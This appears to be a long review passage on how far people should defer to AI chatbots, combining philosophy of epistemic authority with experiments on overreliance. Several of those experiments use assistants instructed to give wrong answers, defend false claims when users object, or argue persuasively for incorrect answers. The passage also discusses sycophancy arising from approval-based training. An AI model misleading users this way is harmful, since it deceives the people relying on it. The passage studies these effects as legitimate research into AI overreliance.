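Lackey would treat experts as advisers, like expert witnesses at a trial, whose testimony jurors weigh with the other evidence. An adviser must also be able to answer questions. In one of Lackey's examples, an oncologist tells a patient he has pancreatic cancer only because a competent colleague, who had no time to explain, told her so. The diagnosis is correct, and she may even know that it is, but she should not assert it as an expert because she could not respond if he challenged it.

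In response to Raz's argument, Lackey points out that a person could let the expert's word outweigh everything else every time and score just as well without discarding her own reasons. That seems right. Lackey also claims that people would do better still if they followed the expert except when the expert's view was highly doubtful. This is true only if their doubts are reliable. In the invented quiz described earlier, User Y worked out 34 questions instead of accepting the assistant's answers, and scored three points lower than User X, who accepted every answer.

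Raz allowed exceptions in clear cases, so he and Lackey would often give the same advice in a given situation. They differ more over whether people need to maintain their own stock of evidence. Lackey thinks they do, and it is hard to see how people could recognise Raz's clear cases without one.

### Whether a chatbot qualifies

A chatbot has no authority over what its users do, unless someone such as an employer gives it some. The philosopher Stephen Darwall gives the example of a financial adviser whose instructions would make a client richer. A client who ignores them may be foolish, but she is not accountable to the adviser. The remaining question is whether a chatbot can be an authority on what to believe.

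On accuracy alone, a chatbot can often meet Raz's test. The pharmacist would probably get closer to her real take-home pay with a good assistant than by guessing. But the test applies separately to each person and subject, and a chatbot takes questions on everything. The same assistant may be reliable on tax law and have no information about the mood in the office she would be joining. Placani stresses that people must be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority meets the conditions, and doubts that they usually can. This is even harder with a chatbot. The owner of a thermometer can test it against another one, but the pharmacist asks about rents today and a rash tomorrow, and good answers about rents are only weak evidence that the answer about the rash will be good.

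Raz also thought that directives should rest on reasons that apply to the people who receive them. An assistant has only the reasons that the pharmacist typed in or that it can guess. Sycophancy raises a problem for Zagzebski's requirement of sincerity. A model trained on people's approval may give a more agreeable answer to someone who has shown what she wants to hear, whereas a thermometer gives the same reading whatever the patient hopes.

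Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that the usual objections to replacing one's own reasons grow stronger when the authority is an AI system. Its successes encourage users to assume that it has already considered whatever they know. It also lacks the hesitation and self-doubt that can give away a struggling human expert. (Chatbots do sometimes express doubt, though users can't be sure that the doubt tracks the errors.) Lange proposes that people defer by default to a system with an established advantage, but hold back in four situations:

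- The question lies outside the area in which the system has proved reliable.
- There is evidence of bias or repeated errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Lange presents this as a way of weighing evidence, but "defer unless" is closer to Raz's view with a list of exceptions. The rule is still usable. The last exception will nearly always apply to personal advice, because people know far more about their own lives than they type. Lange concluded in 2025 that few systems qualified for default deference, and that carefully tested medical imaging tools were among the closest to qualifying. Better models alone would not meet Lange's conditions, which also include continuing reliability checks and a way for users to tell when an exception applies.

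A chatbot seems better suited to the role of adviser, since it will explain its answer, take follow-up questions and respond to the same question repeatedly. Lackey suggests that people who can't tell which expert is more reliable can at least tell which one explains clearly and listens well. Judging chatbots this way is risky, because training on people's approval can make a chatbot explain as clearly and patiently when it is wrong as when it is right. The model also generates its reasons the same way it generates its answer, by predicting text. Still, reasons give the user something to check. If the chatbot cites a tax threshold when it advises the pharmacist to accept, she can look the threshold up, which she couldn't do with the recommendation alone.

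An adviser's answer is evidence to weigh, but a pharmacist asking about tax has almost nothing to weigh it against. If she only gives the answer due weight, she will believe exactly what she would have believed by deferring. To do anything else, she has to check it, which takes time.

### When checking pays

Suppose an analyst gets spreadsheet formulas from an assistant. Let *p* be the chance that a formula is right, *d* the chance that a check finds and repairs an error, *L* the loss from an error that gets through and *c* the cost of checking. If we ignore the risk that a check rejects a right answer, checking pays when

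(1 − *p*) × *d* × *L* > *c*

The left side is the average loss that a check prevents. A check prevents a loss only if the formula is wrong and the analyst catches the mistake. Here are some invented cases, with losses and the effort of checking measured in minutes of her time.

| Case | *p* | *d* | *L* | Average saving | Cost of check | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.95 | 0.5 | 100 | 2.5 | 2 | Yes |
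| Less skilled checker | 0.95 | 0.3 | 100 | 1.5 | 2 | No |
| More accurate assistant | 0.97 | 0.5 | 100 | 1.5 | 2 | No |
| Less skilled checker, higher stakes | 0.95 | 0.3 | 1,000 | 15 | 2 | Yes |

Under the starting assumptions, checking saves the analyst only a little time. If she also wrongly rejected one right formula in a hundred and lost 100 minutes each time, that would add an average of 0.95 minutes per check, and checking would no longer save time overall. But she doesn't have to treat all formulas alike. If the long ones are right only 80% of the time, checking one saves 10 minutes on average.

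When the assistant's accuracy improves from 95% to 97%, she rightly stops checking. This saves her half a minute per formula, or 100 minutes over 200 formulas. Without practice, her *d* slips from 0.5 to 0.3. She then moves to a team with messier data, where the assistant is right only 95% of the time. With her old skill she would start checking again, but with her current skill it isn't worth it, so she keeps accepting the answers. Each decision was reasonable when she made it, but by not checking she lost the skill that would have made checking worthwhile.

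On routine work, she loses only about half a minute per formula this way. She loses more on formulas where an error would waste 1,000 minutes. She should still check those, but each check now saves 15 minutes on average instead of 25, so over ten such formulas she loses the 100 minutes she had gained.

The formula misses this because it treats each answer separately. Checking also keeps the checker in practice, and a complete formula would add the value of that practice to the left side. When the assistant reached 0.97, the analyst should have kept checking if the practice was worth more than half a minute each time, or she could have checked a few formulas to stay in practice. In real life she would struggle to calculate this because she doesn't know *p* or *d*. She also may not notice that she is getting worse at checking, because missing an error feels the same as checking a correct answer.

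Kant similarly thought that people became incapable of using their understanding because their guardians never let them try, and that they would learn to think for themselves after a few mistakes. No guardian stopped the analyst from trying. But by Kant's test she isn't being lazy now, because she lacks the skill.

This supports much of what critics of technology argue. Marcuse held that compliance is reasonable at each step, and the calculation shows how a real loss can build up without anyone being foolish. Shaw and Nave, who call adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender", also say it need not be irrational. But the drop from 0.5 to 0.3 is an assumption, and only experiments can show how much skill people lose. Even a real loss may be worth accepting, as it was for the driver whose satnav saved her ten hours. The calculation also doesn't support Marcuse's further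 claim that habits of compliance spread.

The formula can't address another of the critics' complaints, because it counts only errors in the answer to the question the user asked. If the assistant got the pharmacist's pay, tax and rent right, a check would find no errors, however much she had left out of her question.

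## Experiments in which the assistant gives wrong answers

When an assistant is right, it is hard to tell whether the user checked its answer or copied it, because the result is the same. The difference shows only when the assistant is wrong. Researchers therefore control whether the assistant's advice on each question is right, and count how often people follow it. The more informative experiments also include a group that works without advice, since people make many mistakes on their own.

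The method comes from research on automation in places such as cockpits. In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished misuse of automation (relying on it too much) from disuse (neglecting it when it would have helped). Two years later Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students do a simulated flying task, some of them with an automated aid that was usually right. Students with the aid showed automation bias. They tended to miss events that it failed to flag (errors of omission) and to follow its wrong advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it (errors of commission). The aid only issued alerts and recommendations, whereas a chat assistant can also give arguments for its answer.

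### A chatbot that is wrong half the time

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, applied the method to chat assistants in three preregistered experiments with 1,372 people. They used seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each puzzle has a tempting wrong answer, and reworded them because many people have already seen the originals. In the best-known original, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people think of 10 cents as the ball's price, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The ball costs 5 cents.

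Participants could consult a version of ChatGPT built into the survey, but they didn't have to open it or accept its answers. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer on about half of the puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer on the others, with a short explanation each time.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had the chat, which they opened on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they opened it, they gave the chatbot's answer 93% of the time if it was right and 80% if it was wrong. People who worked alone solved 46% of the puzzles, while people with the chat solved 71% when the chatbot was set to be right and 32% when it was set to be wrong. People with the chat also rated their confidence higher, at an average of 77 out of 100 compared with 65 for those who worked alone, and their confidence did not fall reliably as they met more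 wrong answers.

The 80% figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answer was the one people tend to think of anyway. A participant who thought "10 cents" and then found the same answer in the chat counts as having followed wrong advice, although the advice changed nothing. A better measure is the drop in accuracy, which was 14 percentage points averaged over all the puzzles, including those on which people left the chat closed. If a closed chat had no effect, the whole loss came from the 53% of puzzles on which people opened it, where accuracy must have fallen by about 27 points. On that assumption, consulting the faulty chatbot turned a right answer into a wrong one roughly one time in four, and people would have given most of their other wrong answers without it.

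People with the chat averaged 51% across both kinds of puzzle, five points above the unaided group, even though the chatbot was wrong half the time. A chatbot that was right on only 36% of puzzles would have left them level with the unaided group if they had used it the same way, and current assistants do far better than that on short puzzles. Although the experiment shows that people often fail to catch an assistant's mistakes, it doesn't show that they would be better off without one.

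Shaw and Nave count every case in which someone followed the chatbot's wrong answer as cognitive surrender, a term that implies minimal scrutiny. But they recorded what people answered, not how much they thought about it. Someone who studied the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing gets the same label as someone who copied the answer at once.

### Deadlines, payment and feedback

The second experiment gave some participants 30 seconds per puzzle. On puzzles without the chat, the deadline cut accuracy from 47% to 33%. People followed wrong advice about equally often with a deadline (72%) and without one (75%), although Shaw and Nave had expected the deadline to increase reliance. Among people who opened the chat at least twice, those with a deadline solved 71% of the puzzles when the chatbot was right and 12% when it was wrong.

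In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents for each right answer, entered them in a $20 lottery, and told them immediately whether each answer was right. These participants rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. They also accepted right advice slightly more often, so they were better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more suspicious. Even so, they followed most of the wrong advice. They solved 46% of the puzzles on which the chatbot was set to be wrong, compared with 64% on a puzzle without the chat. Because the same people received both the money and the feedback, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

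Across the three experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. People who enjoyed effortful thinking, or who did well on a two-minute reasoning test, were less likely to follow them. The good reasoners could presumably solve more of the puzzles themselves and so more often had a right answer to defend.

Two figures are cited for how often people followed the wrong answers, 80% and 73%. The 80% figure comes from the first experiment alone and is the one reported in The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*. The 73% figure pools all three experiments, including the people who received payment and feedback and followed wrong advice only 58% of the time. In the pooled data, people rejected the wrong answer and solved the puzzle 20% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7% of the time. The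 80% and 73% figures both exclude puzzles on which the participant never opened the chat.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people that tested whether an assistant makes people less willing to admit they don't know an answer. Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, because a model trained mostly on text is likely to invent them. Their model, Step 3.5 Flash, was nearly always wrong. The uniform is white and red, but the model's recorded answers were blue, yellow, and white with dark blue trim.

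In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could ask the AI declined 6%. In the second, the figures were 44% and 3%. This was the largest drop of the five experiments and the one The Next Web reported. The other three experiments added payments for some participants, who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for "I don't know".

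| Experiment | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third, no payment | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third, payment | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth, no payment | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth, payment | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth, no payment | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth, payment | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The results were similar in the fifth experiment, where the advice appeared automatically. Only the third experiment measured confidence. Without payment, confidence was 76 out of 100 among people with AI, compared with 30 among people without it.

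Unpaid participants with AI seem to have copied most of what they saw. They scored 9% on average. Someone who copied all 18 recorded answers would have scored about 11% at best, because only two included a colour that the researchers accepted as correct (white for the uniform and green for a cartoon turtle).

Payment helped a little. In the fourth experiment, people who stood to gain or lose money asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for the others. Under the payment rule, answering was worthwhile only when a person was more likely to be right than wrong. The table implies that the average participant in that experiment lost about 3 cents over six questions without AI and 36 cents with it. These sums are tiny, and people may take more care over a diagnosis or a job offer. Marcoccia and colleagues also predicted that payment would restore fewer "I don't know" answers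 when AI was available, but none of the three experiments supported this prediction.

The researchers argue that sensible delegation to a reliable tool can't explain these results, because the tool was unreliable. But whether delegation is sensible depends on what a person could have known. The participants got no feedback, and their experience with other assistants would probably have encouraged them to trust this one. When the researchers put the same six questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in July 2026, the models were often right, although all three failed a question about a character's car. Someone who expects an assistant to be right most of the time does better to take its answer than to say "I don't know".

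The fall in right answers is harder to excuse. Unpaid people without AI got about 28% of the questions right, so at least some of those with the AI must have given up an answer they knew or could have worked out. For example, someone who remembers a red and white uniform has good evidence against the answer "blue".

### Errors planted in longer tasks

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted errors in tasks closer to ordinary use than film trivia or trick puzzles. Their 77 participants ranked 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word article about sneezing, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers instructed an assistant based on GPT-4 to include false information and to defend it if a user objected. For example, its summary of the article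 replaced "particulates" with "cells" in describing what a sneeze flushes out. For the article and the trip, the researchers measured overreliance by the share of planted errors that remained in participants' final work. For the ranking, they compared each person's score with and without the assistant.

A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting, and software grouped similar stretches of activity lasting 10 to 60 seconds. The researchers then looked for groups associated with unusually high or low overreliance.

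In the trip task, people who overrelied on the assistant pasted text, often whole paragraphs, five or six times a minute without editing it. Others pasted one to three times and sometimes revised the result. In the ranking task, people who overrelied returned to the chat for each item, while others read the assistant's answer and then finished the ranking themselves. People who overrelied less also tended to read the article or the trip instructions closely at the start.

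In one pattern, nine people relied too much on the assistant despite having doubts. They paused, then typed questions such as "But there is no air on the moon?" The assistant defended its answer, as its instructions required, and they accepted it. One participant, describing a disagreement with the assistant, wrote that "it convinced me". These people scrutinised the answer, but they did so by questioning the assistant that had made the error. Liu and colleagues suggest that they failed to look for outside evidence, though the rules of the ranking task did not allow any.

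The patterns are correlations, some based on very few people. Participants had 15 minutes per task, and the researchers had told them to use the assistant or risk losing some of their pay. Frequent pasting could therefore reflect hurry as much as misplaced trust. A person can also read a paragraph carefully before pasting it, and researchers could not tell this from a log of clicks and keystrokes.

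### Wrong advice from a person

The last of four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people would accept the same wrong answers from another person as from an AI, which none of the experiments described above did. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. They then discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each and answered again. The adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant, and had instructions to argue for a particular answer whether or not it was right.

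On the final question, the adviser always argued against the participant's first answer. When the adviser's answer was wrong, GPT-5 persuaded participants 63% of the time and human advisers 33%. When it was right, the figures were 78% and 65%. This doesn't necessarily mean that people deferred to GPT-5 because it was a machine, since participants weren't told what kind of adviser they had. Those with a human adviser were about evenly split on whether it was an AI, and their guess made no clear difference to whether they changed their answer. GPT-5's advantage may have come mainly from better-sounding arguments. Its messages were about four times as long as the human advisers' messages, and it used mathematics in 59% of its conversations, compared with 13% for human advisers. The human advisers were also ordinary online participants with no special knowledge, so a physics teacher might have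 done much better.

In another of the experiments, some participants talked to an assistant, while others saw only one line stating its answer, which is closer to reading a wrong answer in a book. On a final question that participants had originally answered correctly and with great confidence, 42% of those who talked to the assistant switched to the wrong answer, compared with 17% of those who saw the single line.

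People who were surer of a correct answer were harder to mislead. Jones and colleagues estimate that an AI adviser would mislead 82% of people who were right but only 50% sure, and 60% of those who were right and 90% sure. Even 60% is high, but these advisers, unlike ordinary assistants, were instructed to persuade people.

### When people reject the machine

In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes often avoided it, even when it made better forecasts than a person. They called this algorithm aversion. In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people often preferred an algorithm's judgement to a person's, and called this algorithm appreciation.

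Feedback may explain much of the difference. People in the studies of algorithm aversion had seen the machine fail, whereas Marcoccia and colleagues never told participants that the AI was wrong. In the experiment that compared conversations with single lines, Jones and colleagues told some participants after each question whether they had been right. Among those who talked to the assistant and got this feedback, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 21% on the final question, while one that had always been right persuaded 67%. Without feedback, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded 48% and the one that was always right persuaded 38%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

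In the comparison with human advisers, where all participants got feedback, errors also made GPT-5 less persuasive by a wider margin than they did human advisers. GPT-5 persuaded 90% of participants on the final question if it had been right every time before, but only 55% if it had been wrong half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%. This looks like a form of algorithm aversion, although GPT-5 with the poor record was still at least as persuasive as the human advisers.

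However, feedback did not always protect people. In an earlier experiment, the final question was one that participants had been very unsure about. The assistant had been wrong four times in a row, with feedback each time, but it still persuaded 61% of them. About 40% would have agreed with it by guessing alone.

Some people avoid an assistant without having seen it fail. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, 170 of the 485 participants opened the chat once or never. Without a deadline, they solved about 52% of the puzzles, compared with about 50% for people who used the chat more often. Avoiding the chatbot didn't lower their scores because it was wrong half the time. If it had been more accurate, they would probably have solved fewer puzzles than the people who used it more.

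Outside the laboratory, feedback often comes late, as it would for the pharmacist whose pay estimate used the wrong tax rates. It can also be hard to interpret. Jones and colleagues point out that the results of job applications and business decisions depend on many things besides the assistant's advice, so people may not know whether that advice caused a failure.

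## Experiments that change the form of the machine's answer

To show that an interface causes deference, researchers have to give the same answer to different people in different forms and compare how often each group follows it. If an experiment tests only a chat assistant and people follow its wrong answers 80% of the time, the chat format may have had little effect, because people might have followed the same answers just as often in a leaflet.

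Changing only the form of an answer is hard because a new form usually brings new content with it. An answer's content is its claims and reasons, and its form is how they reach the user, for example as an order, in a conversation or behind a list of links. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes an experiment in which 70 people read either product reviews or a language model's summaries of them. People who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for people who read the originals. The changed content may explain this difference without any deference to a machine, because the researchers deliberately picked cases where the summary drastically changed the review's tone, for instance from negative to positive. People might have been just as willing to buy if a friend had misreported the review in the same way. The comparison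 by Jones and colleagues between a conversation and a one-line answer has a similar problem, since the conversation was more persuasive but also contained arguments that the single line lacked.

### Orders and warnings

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing an order against a plain description. The researchers ran it in 2021, before ChatGPT, with 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to an invented crisis hotline about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose between sending medical help and calling the police. The instructions were to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether a summary described the man as white or African-American, and whether it mentioned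 that he was Muslim.

Some participants decided without AI. The others saw the output of GPT-2, an early language model, in either a directive wording ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or a descriptive one ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence"). For each wording, some people got a model that the researchers had trained to suggest the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men, and the rest got an unbiased model.

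Without AI, neither clinicians nor non-experts showed any detectable bias. When they received instructions from the biased model, both groups became biased. Their odds of calling the police were about 1.5 times as high for African-American men as for white men. For Muslim men, the odds were 1.5 times as high among clinicians and 1.7 times as high among non-experts. When the same model only flagged a risk, neither group showed a detectable gap.

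They also measured how strongly people followed the model, whoever the caller was. The table shows the odds that people called the police when the model pointed to the police, divided by the odds when it did not.

| | Directive, unbiased model | Directive, biased model | Descriptive, unbiased model | Descriptive, biased model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.7 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Non-experts | 2.9 | 3.8 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

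A figure of 1 means the model had no influence. At 2.8, someone who would otherwise call the police in half of all cases would call them in about 74%. Clinical experience gave little protection against the orders.

The wording clearly mattered, but the two versions also differed slightly in content. When the model's output favoured medical help, the directive groups read a recommendation to send it, while the descriptive groups saw no flag. The directive groups therefore got advice on every call and the descriptive groups only on some, which could account for part of the difference. Flagging a "risk of violence" is also a weaker claim than saying the risk is high enough to justify sending the police. A group that read "our model sees little risk of violence" on the remaining calls would have helped to separate these explanations.

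The experiment also had no right answer for each call, so although it shows that people followed the flags less, it can't show whether they judged better. Non-experts more or less ignored the flags, including those from the unbiased model. Clinicians followed the unbiased flags somewhat and the biased ones not at all, as one would hope. Adam and colleagues say they can't be certain why, but suggest that clinicians found the biased model unreasonable because it pointed to the police so often.

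A description can steer people too. *Owning Decisions*, a philosophical paper on AI decision support, argues that descriptive systems leave more of the value judgements to people but still do not provide neutral information. The flag in this experiment drew attention to violence. A flag for "likely to calm down if a nurse talks to him" would have been just as descriptive but would presumably have had a different effect.

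When people ask chat assistants for advice, the answers do not usually sound like the directive version. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) used word lists to compare online advice from people with advice from language models. In the human advice, language urging action outnumbered language validating feelings by about five to one, while in the models' advice, validation outnumbered action by about four to one. Adam and colleagues' directive wording is therefore closer to that of a dispatch system than to that of a typical chat about a personal problem. But assistants do give orders when users ask for them, as Claude did when it scripted messages to a romantic interest.

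Extra wording doesn't always change how closely people follow advice. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), 400 people chose a pension portfolio, received an AI's recommendation and chose again. Adding a rationale to the recommendation had no measurable effect on how close their final choice came to it, which depended mostly on how close their first choice had been. These people had already committed to a choice, whereas the hotline participants saw the model's advice before they decided.

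### Expressed certainty

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of adding an admission of doubt to an AI's answers. In the experiment, 404 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Three groups saw answers that the researchers had adapted from real Microsoft Copilot answers and presented as coming from an invented AI search engine. Half of the eight answers were wrong. One group saw the answers without hedges. For the other two groups, a randomly chosen half of the answers opened with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). The rest of each answer, including its links, stayed the same. A fourth group saw no AI answers, and all four groups could search the web.

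| | No AI | AI without hedges | AI with impersonal hedges | AI with first-person hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 58% | 81% | 78% | 75% |
| Gave the correct answer | 74% | 64% | 68% | 73% |

People who saw the AI's answers without hedges were about ten percentage points less accurate than people who never saw the system, and first-person hedges recovered nearly nine of those points. Because the system was right on exactly half the questions, these averages also give a rough estimate of how often people accepted its errors. By this estimate, when the system was wrong, people gave its answer about two thirds of the time without hedges and about half the time with first-person hedges. People who never saw the system gave those same wrong answers about a third of the time, so the hedges removed less than half of the harm its errors did.

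The random hedges seem to have helped by making people check, even though hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than unhedged ones. In the first-person group, people said they had searched the web for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the unhedged ones. This fits the earlier calculation about when checking is worthwhile. Hedges that tracked real errors would presumably have helped more, since people could have focused on checking the answers that needed it.

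Kim and colleagues conclude that the precise language matters, because only the first-person hedges had a reliable effect compared with no hedges. The evidence for this is weak, since they found no reliable difference in agreement or accuracy when they compared the two kinds of hedge directly. The gap in agreement between hedged and unhedged answers was also larger in the impersonal group (71% and 85%) than in the first-person group (73% and 80%).

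The first-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system in future, so a company that added them would give its customers a worse impression of its product even while improving their results.

Larger differences in stated confidence have larger effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". They also relied on 68% of answers that began "I would answer it's", which expresses no particular confidence. A plainly stated answer may therefore get much of the reliance that an explicit claim of certainty would.

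An expression of certainty or doubt is partly content, since "I'm not sure" is a claim about the answer's reliability. If that claim is true, a user who relies less on the answer is responding to evidence. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the hedges did not indicate which answers were wrong, but the participants could not have known that.

### Conversation and voice

Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, presented the same text in different formats. In two experiments, 1,222 people learned about topics such as appendicitis and the Titanic. Some read a page that looked like Wikipedia, some watched a recording of ChatGPT typing out an answer, and some watched a video of an Alexa speaker reading it aloud. The researchers planted factual errors or contradictions in the texts for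 half of the topics. For example, one text advised people who meet a wolf to make loud noises so that it would not notice them.

In both experiments, people rated the texts as more credible when they heard them from the speaker than when they read them, and they were worse at telling accurate texts from faulty ones when they listened.

The evidence on typed chat is less consistent. In the second experiment, people who watched the chat were worse at telling accurate texts from faulty ones than people who read the page, but the first experiment, which used more topics, found no reliable difference. Anderl and colleagues call the effect of conversation robust, which seems too strong for typed chat. They also cite research that found no difference in credibility between Wikipedia, ChatGPT and plain text when ChatGPT's conversational side was less noticeable.

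Brand names do not explain the results, because in the second experiment some people saw versions without the names and logos, and it made no difference. People said they generally trusted online encyclopedias more than chatbots or voice assistants, yet they rated the texts on the encyclopedia page as less credible. A warning that chatbots are unreliable may therefore have little effect, because people can agree with it and still believe the answer they get.

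People tend to believe what they find easy to read, and participants in these experiments who found the material easier also rated it as more credible. This ease of taking in a text, called fluency, is a common explanation for the appeal of chatbots, but it cannot explain a difference between the chat and the page, because participants found them about equally easy to follow. They found the voice harder to follow than either, and still believed it at least as much. Neither experiment changed fluency by itself, but Anderl and colleagues suggest that researchers could do so with a less readable font.

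The chat and voice formats also made the machine seem more like an intelligent being, and people who felt this more strongly gave higher credibility ratings. This is also a correlation. It fits Weizenbaum's worry about ELIZA, but people may have thought the machine was intelligent because they believed its answers.

Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026), in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, also tested a conversational format that involved no machine. They showed 405 people in Poland four short health texts as an online article, a ChatGPT conversation or a forum post. Two of the texts were false. One promoted urine therapy, and the other said that 80% of people with high blood pressure need no medication. The false texts' credibility averaged 2.2 as an article, 2.6 as a chat and 2.8 as a forum post, on a scale from 1 to 5. The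 format made no reliable difference to the credibility of the true texts, which averaged between 3.1 and 3.2.

Since the forum post did best, the higher ratings for false texts can't be due only to trust in machines. The chat and the forum may have had conversation in common. However, the forum page showed a username that suggested medical expertise, and the article had a photograph and sharing buttons, which may have reminded readers of clickbait. The researchers also excluded 49 people who misidentified the format they had seen. The forum group ended up noticeably smaller than the others, so the groups may no longer have been quite comparable. Frequent chatbot users were neither more nor less taken in by the chat than people who seldom used chatbots.

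Conversation can also make people more critical. In *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information*, people either listened to a conversation about a restaurant or saw a Yelp-style listing, then judged how likely they were to eat there. When the restaurant's inspection grade was missing, those who had heard the conversation were more likely to mention the omission and reacted more negatively. A pause in the conversation made them even more likely to mention it. People easily overlook an empty space in a table, but they notice when a speaker doesn't answer a question and find it evasive. This effect should help users less with a chat assistant, which rarely pauses awkwardly and tends to answer even when it lacks the information.

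All of these experiments on conversation measured what people said, and people can rate advice highly without acting on it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a donation after discussing it with a chatbot, discussing it with another person or receiving no advice. They judged the chatbot more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also more sycophantic. Donations did not differ between the three groups. Donations may be unusually hard to shift, since they depend on what people care about as well as on facts. Even so, the higher credibility ratings for chat and voice do not show that people would do what a chatbot or a speaker told them.

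### A summary in place of a search

Before chat assistants, a person with a question usually got a list of links and had to assemble an answer. A small early study, *Cognitive ease at a cost* (Stadler, Bannert and Sailer, 2024), assigned 91 students to research nanoparticles in sunscreen with either ChatGPT or Google. The ChatGPT group found the work less demanding and gave shallower reasons for their recommendations. But the two groups had read different material, so the content could have caused these differences.

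Melumad and Yun (2025), in *Experimental Evidence Of The Effects Of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, addressed that problem in seven experiments with 10,462 people. Hedrih (2026), in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*, describes several of them. In the first, 1,104 people used either Google or ChatGPT to learn how to plant a vegetable garden, then wrote advice for a friend. In the second, 1,979 people typed a single query and all received the same information, some as a set of linked websites and others as a ChatGPT-style summary. A third experiment, about healthier living, used the same company for both formats by comparing Google's ordinary results with its AI Overview, a summary at the top of the results page.

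Across the experiments, people who learned from summaries spent less time learning and said they had learned fewer new things. They put less thought into their advice and felt less ownership of it. Their advice was also shorter and varied less from person to person. infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) adds that 1,501 other people, who didn't know where the advice came from, found the advice based on summaries less helpful and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

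Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, object that Melumad and Yun measured learning by asking people how much they had learned, and that some participants may have already known more about gardening than others. Differences in prior knowledge are not very worrying, because random assignment in such large groups should have spread the keen gardeners evenly. The objection to self-reports is stronger, but it does not apply to the length of the advice or to the ratings by strangers. Zhi and colleagues also note that the stakes were low and the task included no conflicting sources.

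That last point limits what the experiments can show about deference. Participants did not see a wrong claim they could have caught, and someone who writes three short tips about tomatoes has not necessarily given up any judgement. The experiments do show that a ready-made summary leads people to do less work on the same facts. This probably leaves them with less knowledge to help them notice when a later answer is wrong, but that is an inference.

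Melumad and Yun still found shallower learning when the summary included live web links, so the lack of sources in many summaries probably doesn't fully explain the effect. One reason may be that people don't open the links. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, every AI answer came with links. Participants clicked on one for roughly a third of the answers, but claimed to have read the linked sources for about two thirds. One participant said it was enough for a link's title to agree with the AI. People without the AI drew on their own web search for about 93% of their answers, compared with about 19% for people who saw AI answers without hedges.

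Neither study tests whether sources keep people from accepting wrong answers. To test that, researchers would have to give two groups the same wrong answer, show only one group a link to a page that contradicts it, and compare how many people in each group accept it.

Summaries can also be the better choice when time is short. Zhi and colleagues gave 393 people the same set of documents and asked them to write a reasoned decision, with a chatbot available at the start, throughout, near the end or never. With only ten minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays than those who began alone. With thirty minutes, those who began alone did better. The thirty-minute result is the main reason to think that chatbots do harm by taking away people's chance to work through the material first, which people with ten minutes have little time to do anyway.

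### Whether giving the order matters

The causal evidence is strongest for directive wording and expressed certainty, because people made different decisions when researchers changed a phrase. There is good evidence that voice raises credibility ratings, and weaker evidence that typed conversation does. The evidence does not show that fluency or missing sources make people defer.

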